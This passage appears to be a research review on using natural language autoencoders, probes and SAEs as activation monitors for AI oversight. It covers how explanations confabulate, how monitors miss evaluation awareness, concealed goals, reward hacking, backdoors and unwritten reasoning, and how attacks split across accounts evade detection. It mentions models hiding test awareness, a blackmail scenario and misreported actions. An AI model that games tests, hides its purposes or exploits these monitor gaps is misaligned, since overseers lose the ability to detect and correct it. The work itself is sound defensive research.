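The second column somewhat overstates the problem for a monitor, because a correct claim about something the model never wrote down would also count as unsupported. But many errors are inventions. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

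More training doesn't solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the Claude NLAs' rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In Zhang and Turner's run on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims that a judge rated true fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. These studies used different judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but none found that reinforcement learning made a normally initialized NLA more truthful.

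The explanations nevertheless became more informative. Lek and colleagues paired each text with a very similar one that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and compared their explanations. After the warm start, a judge was typically two to three times as confident in the correct answer when given the matching explanation as when given the other one. A few hundred training steps later, the factor was between 3 and 11. An explanation can therefore help a judge answer a question correctly even if most of its claims are wrong.

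Zhang and Turner also tested how accurate explanations must be for the reconstructor to work. They instructed Claude to write false warm-start summaries and trained an NLA on them. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3% of its claims were false. In another run, they ended every warm-start summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed that sentence within 100 steps. Training evidently eliminates text that is the same for every activation, because it takes up space and conveys nothing about the activation, but a false claim can survive if it varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can learn.

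### Why the reconstruction score cannot check a single claim

If true claims contribute more to the reconstruction, an operator might check a claim by deleting it and seeing whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were too noisy for checking individual claims.

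Šekrst and Geld doubt that the averages measure truth, because a false claim should then contribute nothing, whether or not it was on topic. They argue that the ordering reflects how close each claim's wording brings the reconstruction to the original vector, and that true claims rank highest because they are usually the closest.

Instead of deleting claims, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims by the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer with false alternatives and measured the change in reconstruction. Only about 2% of the substitutions made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing by that rate as a rough correction still gives less than 8%. Paraphrasing the explanations barely affected the reconstruction score, while masking their content words sharply lowered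 it, so the reconstructor seems to depend on the gist of an explanation.

### Identifying an activation and describing it truthfully

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, an October 2026 draft by Kevin Denamganaï, attributes this weakness to the training objective. The loss does not compare rival accounts of an activation, so training does not require an explanation to rule any of them out. But if an agent has deleted a log file, an overseer needs to know whether it was tidying up or hiding evidence, and an explanation is useful only if it favors the true account over the false one.

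The claim that training never rules anything out is slightly too strong. If a text fits several different activations, the reconstructor's best guess is close to their average, which is a poor match for each of them. Training therefore does reward texts that separate one activation from another, though only indirectly. Lek and colleagues show where this pressure stops. For activations and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest possible average loss for a text $z$ is

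$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations for which the verbalizer writes $z$. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. A text that narrows them down to left or right has ruled out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still zero. The loss stays at 2, exactly as if the text had conveyed nothing.

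Lek and colleagues propose *Flow-NLA* as a remedy. Its reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to remove the noise, so a text helps if it rules out some of the candidates. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in informativeness and limited the growth of confabulation. The new objective still rewards a text for predicting the activation rather than for being right about the transcript, so false claims can earn reward.

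Denamganaï tested his argument on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 conversations from the WildChat collection and one activation near the end of each. The reconstructor stood in for the human overseer. It turned each candidate account $c$ into a vector, which he compared with the real activation $h$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(R(c),\, h\big)$$

He first compared the verbalizer's explanation with eight explanations of activations from other conversations. The correct explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrite the explanation to change one claim and keep nearly everything else the same, in one case replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A judge discarded rewrites that kept the meaning, such as "advantages" for "benefits". The original scored higher than the remaining rewrites only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50%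 by chance, with a standard error of 6.7% over 35 conversations.

The score was more sensitive to wording than to whether the claims were true. The reconstruction from an unedited explanation was already at an angle of about 22 degrees to the real activation. Changing one claim to a false one increased this angle by an average of 0.06 degrees, while using an explanation from another conversation increased it by about 24 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a false claim.

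The verbalizer and reconstructor could also have developed a private code, in which words carry meanings specific to the pair. Dingeto found this in all five standard training runs on synthetic data. The reconstruction depended on false wording, and a separately trained reconstructor did not respond to that wording in the same way. The released NLA shows little sign of this. When an outside model reworded its explanations, the median change in the reconstruction was only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved the reconstruction by 15.2% of that distance. The reconstructor evidently relies on the ordinary meaning of the English text, so a private code doesn't explain the 60.2%.

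### What the 60.2% result supports

The sample is too small to show that the reconstructor does better than chance, since the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%. With the same average and spread, excluding 50% would take nearly 60 conversations. There is some sign of a weak effect, because replacing one word mechanically, without necessarily making a claim false, gave results between 48% and 51%. All results come from a single released NLA with a 7-billion-parameter target, and larger verbalizers may preserve details better.

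Denamganaï treats the result as an upper limit for a human reader, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the score uses the real activation, which a person can't see. But the score reduces each comparison to a single angle, whereas a person could notice that two sentences contradict each other or recognize an implausible claim from general knowledge. The test is therefore better evidence about the reconstruction score than about what a careful reader can conclude.

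The draft also assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. This is a serious weakness because Lek and colleagues could not find support for 92.6% of the claims made by the released NLA for this same target model. Replacing a false claim with another falsehood doesn't test whether the score favors truth. For example, if half the claims were false before they were altered, and the score was equally likely to favor either falsehood, an overall result of 60.2% would mean about 70% on the true claims. Repeating the test with only verified claims would resolve this.

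The rival claims are all about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could check them without an NLA. The test doesn't cover claims about what the model intends or believes, which matter most to an overseer, and the score might be better or worse at distinguishing those. Even so, the 320 correct matches show that an explanation can be matched to the right activation and still give little support to any particular claim in it. An operator should not treat a high FVE or successful matching as evidence that a flagged conversation is dangerous.

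Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion by argument alone in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also from October 2026. They divide an explanation into clauses that identify a state and clauses that characterize it. In their example, an explanation describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the state well enough for the reconstructor, so the clause about softening bad news, which describes the state's role, could be false without lowering the score.

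Šekrst and Geld's argument covers the claims that Denamganaï could not test. Anthropic's deletion experiment didn't test them either, because it used only claims about the input text. But Denamganaï's result suggests that Šekrst and Geld trust identifying clauses too much. "Trademark" and "copyright" both identify what the conversation is about, and the score barely differs between them, so reconstruction supports an explanation's identifying content as a whole rather than each detail.

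### Does the verbalizer only reconstruct the text?

One objection to NLAs is that they may be prone to the same text inversion as activation oracles. The verbalizer could score well by guessing the transcript and summarizing it, because the reconstructor is adapted from the target model and would produce a similar activation when processing the summary.

Several findings support this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed explanations that repeat sentences from the input word for word. They also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all their main tests. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use explanations from another model's verbalizer, with a loss equivalent to undoing about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of what the explanations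 convey is therefore not specific to the model that produced the activation. The draft also cites work by Millicent Li and colleagues showing that the transcript alone is enough to solve existing benchmarks for activation-reading models, and that these models often report their own knowledge instead of the target's. It is hard to rule out that an NLA does the same, because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, with the same knowledge.

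Some explanations contain information that the transcript does not, which is evidence against the objection. In the language-switching case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, explanations mentioned Russian before the user's reference to vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, explanations repeatedly named the language the model later switched to and almost never named others. Verbalizers have also recovered secret words that models had learned to conceal.

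In another case, a calculator was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A reader could have guessed this from the transcript but not confirmed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked it with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much different SAE features contributed to an output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more strongly than the tool's result did.

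Both sides are probably right about different parts of an explanation. In the open-model NLAs, most of the text appears to be an error-prone summary of the input, while a smaller part can reveal something else. To look for that part, an operator can give an ordinary language model the transcript and ask it the judge's question. If that model finds the same problem, the NLA has added nothing. If only the explanation mentions the problem, the NLA has either detected something hidden or produced a false claim.

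A controlled test could measure how often each happens. Denamganaï proposes adding a vector to the model's activations while leaving the transcript unchanged, which would produce two different internal states for the same text. A monitor that reads only the transcript could not tell the two states apart, so any success above chance would have to come from the activations.

### A checking procedure

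An operator can start by having the judge separate claims about the conversation from claims about the model, then check the claims about the conversation against the transcript. Small errors of detail are normal, so a wrong name is no reason to reject an explanation, but an explanation that gets the subject wrong deserves little trust. Passing this check is only weak evidence for the claims about the model, because an explanation can correctly describe a request for tax advice and still be wrong that the model plans to mislead the user.

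Next, an investigator can check whether a claim recurs. The verbalizer chooses its words partly at random, so running it again on the same activation gives a different text, and a claim it invented by chance may disappear. The investigator can also compare explanations from neighboring positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. In the calculator case, however, explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A claim that appears at only one position may therefore be correct, and its location can help an investigator interpret it.

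Sampling an explanation repeatedly removes only random errors. Suppose 1% of explanations wrongly indicate deception. If the errors are independent, the chance that two further samples both repeat one is 1 in 10,000. But if the verbalizer always misreads certain fiction as deception, every sample will contain the same error. The operator therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the verbalizer.

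A probe or an SAE can check an explanation, because both read the activation directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between explanations and active SAE features, but the features were often broader than the claims. For example, an active "deception" feature is evidence that deception is involved, but it doesn't confirm who is deceiving whom. If a deception probe flagged the conversation, its score doesn't count as new evidence. The operator should then use a probe trained on different data or, preferably, for a different aspect of the claim.

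Dingeto tested probes as claim checkers on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The probe's score separated the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.82. He then trained Pythia further with an extra objective, RECAP, that keeps chosen content easy for a probe to read, and the AUC rose to 0.96. When he edited explanations to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe on the model without RECAP did no better than chance, while the probe on the RECAP model still had an AUC of 0.95. RECAP increased the model's prediction error only slightly, but it requires access to the model's training and a list of the content to protect.

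The most demanding check is an intervention. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the clause and steering the target with the result, as in the rabbit example. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the clause, and the operator should mark the clause as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the operator can see whether steering changes the target's behavior as the clause implies.

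Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on a request for an odd number. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had a weaker effect. This shows that the information about the reward affected the model's choice. As Šekrst and Geld point out, it doesn't show whether the model held a belief about its reward or only represented an instruction in the prompt. A failed intervention is also inconclusive, since steering changed the rhyme only about half the time.

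### How checking uses up the savings

If the verbalizer writes $s$ samples at each of $w$ neighboring positions, the overhead for flagged conversations becomes

$$\text{overhead} = \varphi \times f \times s \times w \times r \times L$$

Taking three samples at each of four positions produces 12 explanations instead of one. In the running example, this raises the overhead of full-sized explanations for 5% of positions from 6.6% to 79% of the target's compute. With explanations 40% shorter and a verbalizer a tenth of the size, the overhead rises from 0.39% to 4.7%. Those two savings cut compute by a factor of about 17, but the twelvefold repetition reduces the net saving to a factor of only 1.4.

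The operator can avoid most of this by rechecking only the explanations that indicate a problem. The first pass produces about 1 million explanations. If 1% of those from harmless conversations are misleading, about 10,000 need rechecking. The 90 harmful conversations can add at most 9,000 more. Writing 11 further explanations for each of these 19,000 would add no more than 1.4% of the target's compute with the full-size verbalizer, or about 0.08% with the smaller verbalizer and shorter texts. Rechecking only these explanations cannot find problems the first pass missed.

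The table compares the checks for one suspicious 130-token explanation in a 2,000-token conversation. One unit is the compute the target uses to process one token. The verbalizer is as large as the target and generates 171 tokens per second, and the judge is a tenth of the target's size.

| Check | Compute | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Existing probe | Less than 0.000001 | Practically none |
| SAE with 131,072 features | 0.015 | Practically none |
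| Comparison with the transcript | About 220 | A fraction of a second |
| Two more samples at the same position | 260 | 0.8 seconds |
| One sample at each of the nine previous positions | 1,170 | 0.8 seconds |
| Deleting each of ten claims in turn and reconstructing | About 870 | A fraction of a second |
| Steering test with 20 replies of 200 tokens | About 4,200 | At least 2 seconds |

Deleting claims isn't worth the compute, because it takes several times as much as the original explanation and gives an unreliable result. Probes and SAE features take so little compute that an operator should use them whenever a suitable one exists. The transcript comparison takes less compute per explanation when several explanations come from the same conversation, because the judge can keep the transcript in its cache and use only about 18 units on each further explanation.

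### Which checks fit into a live pause

A monitor could generate the first explanation in 0.8 seconds, have the judge read it, and then generate 11 more in parallel in another 0.8 seconds. The transcript comparison and the probe can run during the second round. The pause would last about two seconds, or about six with the 500-token explanations of the Claude NLAs. Each suspicious explanation would need 11 idle verbalizer streams.

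Steering could also finish in a few seconds, but it is difficult to automate because someone has to decide in advance what change in behavior would support the claim. The language of the reply is an obvious measure for "the model is treating the user as Russian", but the right measure for "the model is hiding evidence" depends on the task. If the target is an agent, its alternative replies must also run in an isolated copy of its environment, so that actions such as deleting a file don't affect the real one. This check is better suited to an agent that is already on hold, or to an investigation afterward.

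Šekrst and Geld recommend requiring stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. In a live monitor, a single explanation could be enough to log a conversation or briefly hold the next tool call. Keeping the agent on hold could require agreement between repeated explanations and an independent probe. Before the agent is permanently stopped or a user is banned, a person should read the transcript and check that the case doesn't rest on an untested claim about intent. Until someone tests such a claim, the monitor should record it as a hypothesis, in a separate field from the claims the transcript confirms.

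## What a tripwire on activations can and cannot detect

How far an operator can rely on a tripwire depends on what it is meant to detect. Researchers have tested whether activation readers can detect a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested, words it conceals, reward hacking, and reasoning it never writes down. The evidence is strongest for concealed words and weakest for unwritten reasoning.

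### Unspoken belief that a conversation is a test

Developers test models on the assumption that they will behave the same way in real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, which makes a good result weaker evidence. Developers usually look for this *evaluation awareness* by having a language model search the tested model's written reasoning, but that method is becoming less informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated without prompting in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

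Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Opus 4.6 was aware of a test but did not write this down. They used the rule described earlier, under which a transcript is positive if any of 50 random explanations mentions a test. A grading model counted explanations that referred to a test, such as "this is a safety evaluation context", but not those that only described test-like material, such as "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

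Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although it never mentioned being tested there. The rate was below 1% in real Claude.ai conversations from users who had opted in to training. Ten of the 16 evaluations in the study had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never wrote about being tested.

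The method also flagged two of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations probably reflected the topic rather than a belief that the conversation itself was a test. A live monitor would wrongly flag users who build tests for the same reason.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measured rate changed when the belief should have changed. They computed the difference between the model's activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and for a matched control prompt. Adding this difference to the activations raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question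 became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

These checks show that the explanations respond to something related to testing, but neither shows that the model believes it is being tested. Steering adds a vector that represents testing, and a verbalizer might describe that vector whatever the model concludes from it. Realistic prompts contain less test-like text, so a verbalizer that only summarized the text would also mention tests less often. Such summarizing could also explain the low rate on real conversations.

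The percentages are not calibrated either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time, and they call it arbitrary to count a transcript if any of its 50 tokens produces a hit. If the explanations were independent, a rate of 26% would mean that about 0.6% of individual explanations indicated awareness. The same model's rate would then be 45% with 100 tokens per transcript and 95% with 500. With 500 tokens, the rate for the Claude Code transcripts would rise from 4% to 34%. An operator who changes the number of tokens therefore has to measure the rate on ordinary traffic again.

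The study's clearest example of suspicion that a text search would miss came from a simulated scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. The model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Over the whole evaluation, however, the NLA found awareness of being tested less often than a plain search of the written reasoning did, because it was applied to random tokens, which usually missed the short passages where the model wrote out its suspicions. A monitor should always search the text as well, because a text search covers every token.

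Probes could cover every token too, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model tested. However, the labels record where a prompt came from, and a model can misclassify a benchmark question as an ordinary request or a user's jailbreak attempt as a test, so the AUC does not directly measure how well the probe detects evaluation awareness.

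*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to label each conversation by whether the model believes it is being evaluated. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to leave both the symbol and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. The resulting model used the symbol on 91% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and in 8% of conversations from WildChat, the public chat collection. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it never used the symbol without a system prompt. With a system prompt identifying it as one of the fictional models, the rate was 5%, and adding a statement that the conversation was an evaluation raised it to 94%. Labels based on the source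 of a prompt would therefore often be wrong for this model.

The researchers tested ten probes, 22 J-lens readouts and activation oracles on activations from before the symbol appeared. None consistently predicted it better than chance. They did not test NLAs, and they built every reader on the original model, so the fine-tuning may have changed the activations in ways that made them harder to read. The symbol is also a trained habit that may not match the model's belief exactly. Still, this test measured whether a reader can classify a single conversation, which a tripwire has to do and the Opus study could not test. For now, operators can use readings of evaluation awareness to compare groups of transcripts, but should not use them to decide whether to act on a single conversation.

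### Words and purposes that a model conceals

Concealed words are easier to study because the researchers know the right answer. Torrielli and colleagues tested unchanged verbalizers on twelve fine-tuned models, three for each of the four open models, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the secret word. The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

A control shows that the word came from the activations. The researchers gave the three versions of each model identical prompts that contained none of the three words. On these prompts, explanations named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have produced the same result for all three versions.

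At these rates, eight explanations would name the word at least once in 70% to 92% of transcripts if positions were independent. But the researchers could search for the word because they already knew it. An operator who doesn't know it would have to notice that "moon" keeps appearing in explanations of unrelated conversations. The fine-tuning also made the word relevant to almost everything these models did. A plan that a model forms in one conversation would probably leave fewer traces.

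Blasi Núñez and colleagues made the fine-tuning itself easier to see by explaining *activation differences*. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt $x$ and subtracted one activation from the other at the same position $p$:

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}) - h_p(x;\,\theta_{\text{original}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model's weights. The subtraction removes what the two activations share, including much of what they represent about the text, and leaves mostly what the fine-tuning changed. The researchers gave this difference to the released verbalizers without retraining them.

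Tests of 20 secret words in each of the four open models, using neutral prompts, recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned versions. The signal was weaker within the user's message than before it, and the chance that at least one of four explanations from within the message included the word was mostly below 30%. The results for two words were misleading because "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared in explanations for nearly every version, whatever its secret word. An operator should therefore compare a suspicious word's frequency with its frequency in other fine-tuned versions of the same model.

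One such check on each new version of a model takes little compute. For Qwen, four explanations at each of the 19 positions in the study would take about 10,000 generated tokens. Computing differences throughout live conversations would mean also running the original model on the same text, which would double the compute even before the verbalizer generates any explanations.

A broad change in behavior is harder to identify than a single word. The same researchers examined three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Such narrow training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated topics. An auditing agent used each method's output to try to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.67 with NLA explanations, 3.18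 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no training and combines vocabulary readouts with steering. An agent that could only chat with the models scored 1.80.

The explanations often contained the answer, financial advice, but usually opened with a genre label, such as "blog-style article", and mentioned the advice only in passing. The agent mistook the recurring label for the main finding. A live judge could make the same mistake, so it should be told to ignore descriptions of format.

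An NLA also becomes less accurate if fine-tuning changes the target too much. For the secret-word versions of Llama-3.3-70B, FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the secret, while the three smaller models showed little or no loss. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, and reconstruction became so poor that the researchers considered the original NLA unusable. An operator should measure FVE on each new version before trusting an existing NLA.

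Further training can adapt the verbalizer to differences, but it can also narrow what the explanations cover. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning with a bonus for naming the secret word. On seven fine-tuned models held out from training, the share of explanations naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. But the likelihood that Qwen's explanations used words such as "hint" or "secret" fell by an average of nine percentage points. The retrained verbalizer would therefore be better for finding the content of a secret, but the original might be better for detecting signs that the model is hiding something.

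### Reward hacking

Reward hacking leaves evidence in more places, because an agent has to act to satisfy the grader. An operator can read the agent's activations or those of a second model that reads the agent's transcript.

The agent's own activations are the more direct source, since they may represent a purpose that the transcript conceals. The evidence for reading them with an NLA comes mainly from individual audit cases, such as the script in which Claude Mythos Preview declared that it had not used a macro. The SAE-based detector for fine-tuned models covers more examples, but it may detect the fine-tuning rather than individual hacks. An operator who wants to use an NLA also needs one for the agent being monitored, and few have one for a frontier agent.

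Bowkis and Africa's July 2026 study tests the second approach, with small models judging transcripts from stronger agents. The idea is that a weak monitor may represent signs of cheating but fail to report them in its verdict. The monitors were Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the transcripts came from the TRACE, MALT and Terminal-Wrench collections. Terminal-Wrench has a complete version, one with the agent's incriminating statements rewritten, and one with only tool calls and their outputs.

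Explanations at eight evenly spaced positions did better than the monitor's yes-or-no verdict only on MALT. Explanations at the token where the monitor answered a question about cheating did better than the verdict on MALT and TRACE, but not on the complete version of Terminal-Wrench, which included the agent's own commentary.

A classifier trained on the monitor's written reasoning recovered more of the hacks that the verdict had missed than one trained on the monitor's explanations, though the explanations caught some hacks that the reasoning did not. An operator who can let the monitor reason in writing should therefore use that reasoning first and treat the explanations as a second signal.

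A probe on the monitor's activations did best overall. The classifiers run on the explanations also needed labeled examples, so an operator with such labels would do better to train a probe. Explanations are still useful for showing a reviewer what the monitor may have detected.

These results also depend on what the transcript contains, because the monitor has no access to the agent's activations. It can't represent a hidden purpose that doesn't affect the transcript. We don't yet know whether an NLA on the agent itself would reliably reveal such purposes.

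### Reasoning within one forward pass

Models do some reasoning within a *forward pass*, the single run through the layers that produces one token, and this reasoning does not appear in the transcript. If models become able to plan elaborate misbehavior this way, a monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss it, and activations may be the only place to detect it.

The main evidence on whether NLAs can reveal this kind of reasoning is Hu and Greenblatt's June 2026 test, in which three open models answered about 900 math problems without writing out their work. Few of the NLAs' explanations resembled a chain of thought, even when the models went on to answer the easiest problems correctly.

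The explanations were also poor at predicting the answer. On the easiest problems, 84% of explanations before Gemma-3-27B's correct answers mentioned the answer, but only 42% presented it as the most likely one. Before the 78 wrong answers, 47% of explanations mentioned the answer the model was about to write, and none presented it as the most likely. In this test, the explanations were least informative before wrong answers, but a monitor is most useful when the model is about to do something wrong.

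Even a good explanation can be hard to interpret, as one wrong answer shows. Gemma was asked for the smallest positive $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. It answered 561, but the correct answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63. The explanation described a search for the smallest *pseudoprime*, a composite number that passes a common test for primes, and mentioned Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. That seems to explain the error. When the researchers edited the mistake out of the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it answered 6.

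However, another language model, Claude Opus, guessed the same mistake without seeing the explanation. Steering vectors made from other problems also corrected Gemma's answer 17% of the time. The explanation may be right, but this evidence can't distinguish it from a good guess based on the problem and the answer.

Two further tests make confabulation hard to rule out. In the first, the researchers varied the price in a problem about buying cans of soup. For all three models, the average activation across these variants was closer to the real activation than the NLA's reconstruction was, so the NLAs' errors were larger than the differences caused by the price. Gemma's NLA still captured some of those differences, but Qwen's apparently captured none.

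In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation explanations from the problem statements. The best of ten imitations reconstructed the activation as well as the real explanation did, although a single imitation usually did worse. An explanation can therefore reconstruct the activation well while containing only what the problem statement suggests. This doesn't show that the real explanations are invented, because choosing the best of ten requires access to the activation.

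The models may also have done little reasoning for the explanations to reveal. Most problems were too hard for them to answer immediately, and many of the answers may have been guesses. The calculator case in Claude Opus 4.6, where SAE features supported the explanation, suggests that an NLA can sometimes detect an intermediate result in a larger model, but it does not show that an operator could follow an unwritten plan step by step.

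### What better explanations would not fix

Even if every explanation were accurate, the monitor might not read the activation that contains the relevant information. An NLA reads one layer, and a model can store a fact at one token and retrieve it later through attention. The rhyme experiment illustrates the effect of the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line with one built from the explanation about a mouse, and the rhyme stayed the same. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer at which earlier research had located the planning. An operator monitoring a new model usually won't know which layer matters. Probes can read every layer with very little compute, so they are better for broad coverage.

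Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with an implanted backdoor, for instance, may be unable to name the phrase that activates it, even though other techniques can find that phrase in the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would detect such information, but say this has not obviously hindered their audits so far. Linear probes and SAEs, in turn, can miss information that isn't stored along a single direction. An NLA might be able to read that information, which is a good reason to use both kinds of tool.

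An accurate explanation of one activation doesn't show what the model does with the information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes truths about the conversation, truths about the model's state at one point, and truths about the whole process, such as what the model plans. Overseers usually want the last kind. If an explanation shows that a model represents a user's political opinion, for example, the operator still needs to know whether the opinion changed the answer.

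Sood tested this with two of the released NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*. He had the target models answer each question twice, once as written and once with an added influence, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. He counted an answer as swayed if it changed toward the suggested option. He then trained a classifier on the words of the explanations. On survey questions, it identified the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98 and, where he could measure it, the direction of the influence with an AUC of at least 0.81. Its AUC for detecting whether the influence had changed the answer was only 0.58 to 0.60, no better than that of a classifier given only the answer.

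The activations contained more information than the explanations conveyed. In the test with the claim about most people's choice, a probe reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the explanations. The gap was smaller when the influence was a short biography and a stated preference, with 0.68 for the probe and 0.60 for the explanations. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on this exact question. Sood suspects that NLA training never rewards a verbalizer for reporting the connection. In support of this, adding a true sentence about whether the model had been swayed improved the reconstruction no more than adding a false one.

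An operator can sometimes test for an influence on the model's answer without reading activations. If the influence is a removable part of the prompt, the operator can run the model again without it and see whether the answer changes. Sood obtained his labels this way, and it requires generating only one additional reply. The method doesn't work when the influence comes from the model's training, or when the operator can't tell which part of a long conversation to remove.

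A tripwire can also miss harm that is spread over many conversations. Someone could split the work for an attack into twenty requests that each look ordinary. If nothing available to the model links them, its activations will not represent an attack in any of them, and the monitor can only combine weak signs across conversations. Suppose each of an attacker's conversations produces a score that is 1.3 times as likely from an attacker as from an ordinary user. If the conversations are independent, 20 of them give a combined ratio of $1.3^{20}$, or about 190. With one attacker among 10,000 accounts, the probability that the account is the attacker's is still only about 2%. After 40 conversations, it would be about 78%. An operator would have to store scores by account to combine them, and an attacker could avoid detection by using many accounts. If each request looks exactly like ordinary traffic,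 the ratio is 1 and combining scores does not help.

Finally, a monitor may face harms that nobody trained a detector to find. In a two-stage system, these reach the verbalizer only if a detector happens to flag them or the random audit of unflagged traffic includes them. An SAE's dictionary may also lack the relevant concept. In Anthropic's audit of the model trained to exploit errors in reward models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them. Training pressure can also change a model's activations so that detectors that work today stop working.

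### Why silence is weak evidence of safety

All these gaps make an alarm more informative than the absence of one. Silence has its own likelihood ratio, just as an alarm does. It is the chance of no alarm when there is a problem divided by the chance of no alarm when there isn't. With recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, this is

$$\Lambda_{\text{silence}} = \frac{1 - R}{1 - F}$$

As with an alarm, the ratio multiplies the odds of a problem. Silence hardly changes the estimate when the ratio is near 1 and is strong evidence of safety when it is near 0.

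Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a transcript contains a problem, and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows how this estimate changes. The recalls of 5% and 18% come from the earlier example of 50 random explanations and a 20-token passage.

| Recall | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance of a problem after silence | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
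|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | 9.6% | 36% |
| 18% | 0.83 | 8.4% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 5.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.1% | 91% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 92% |

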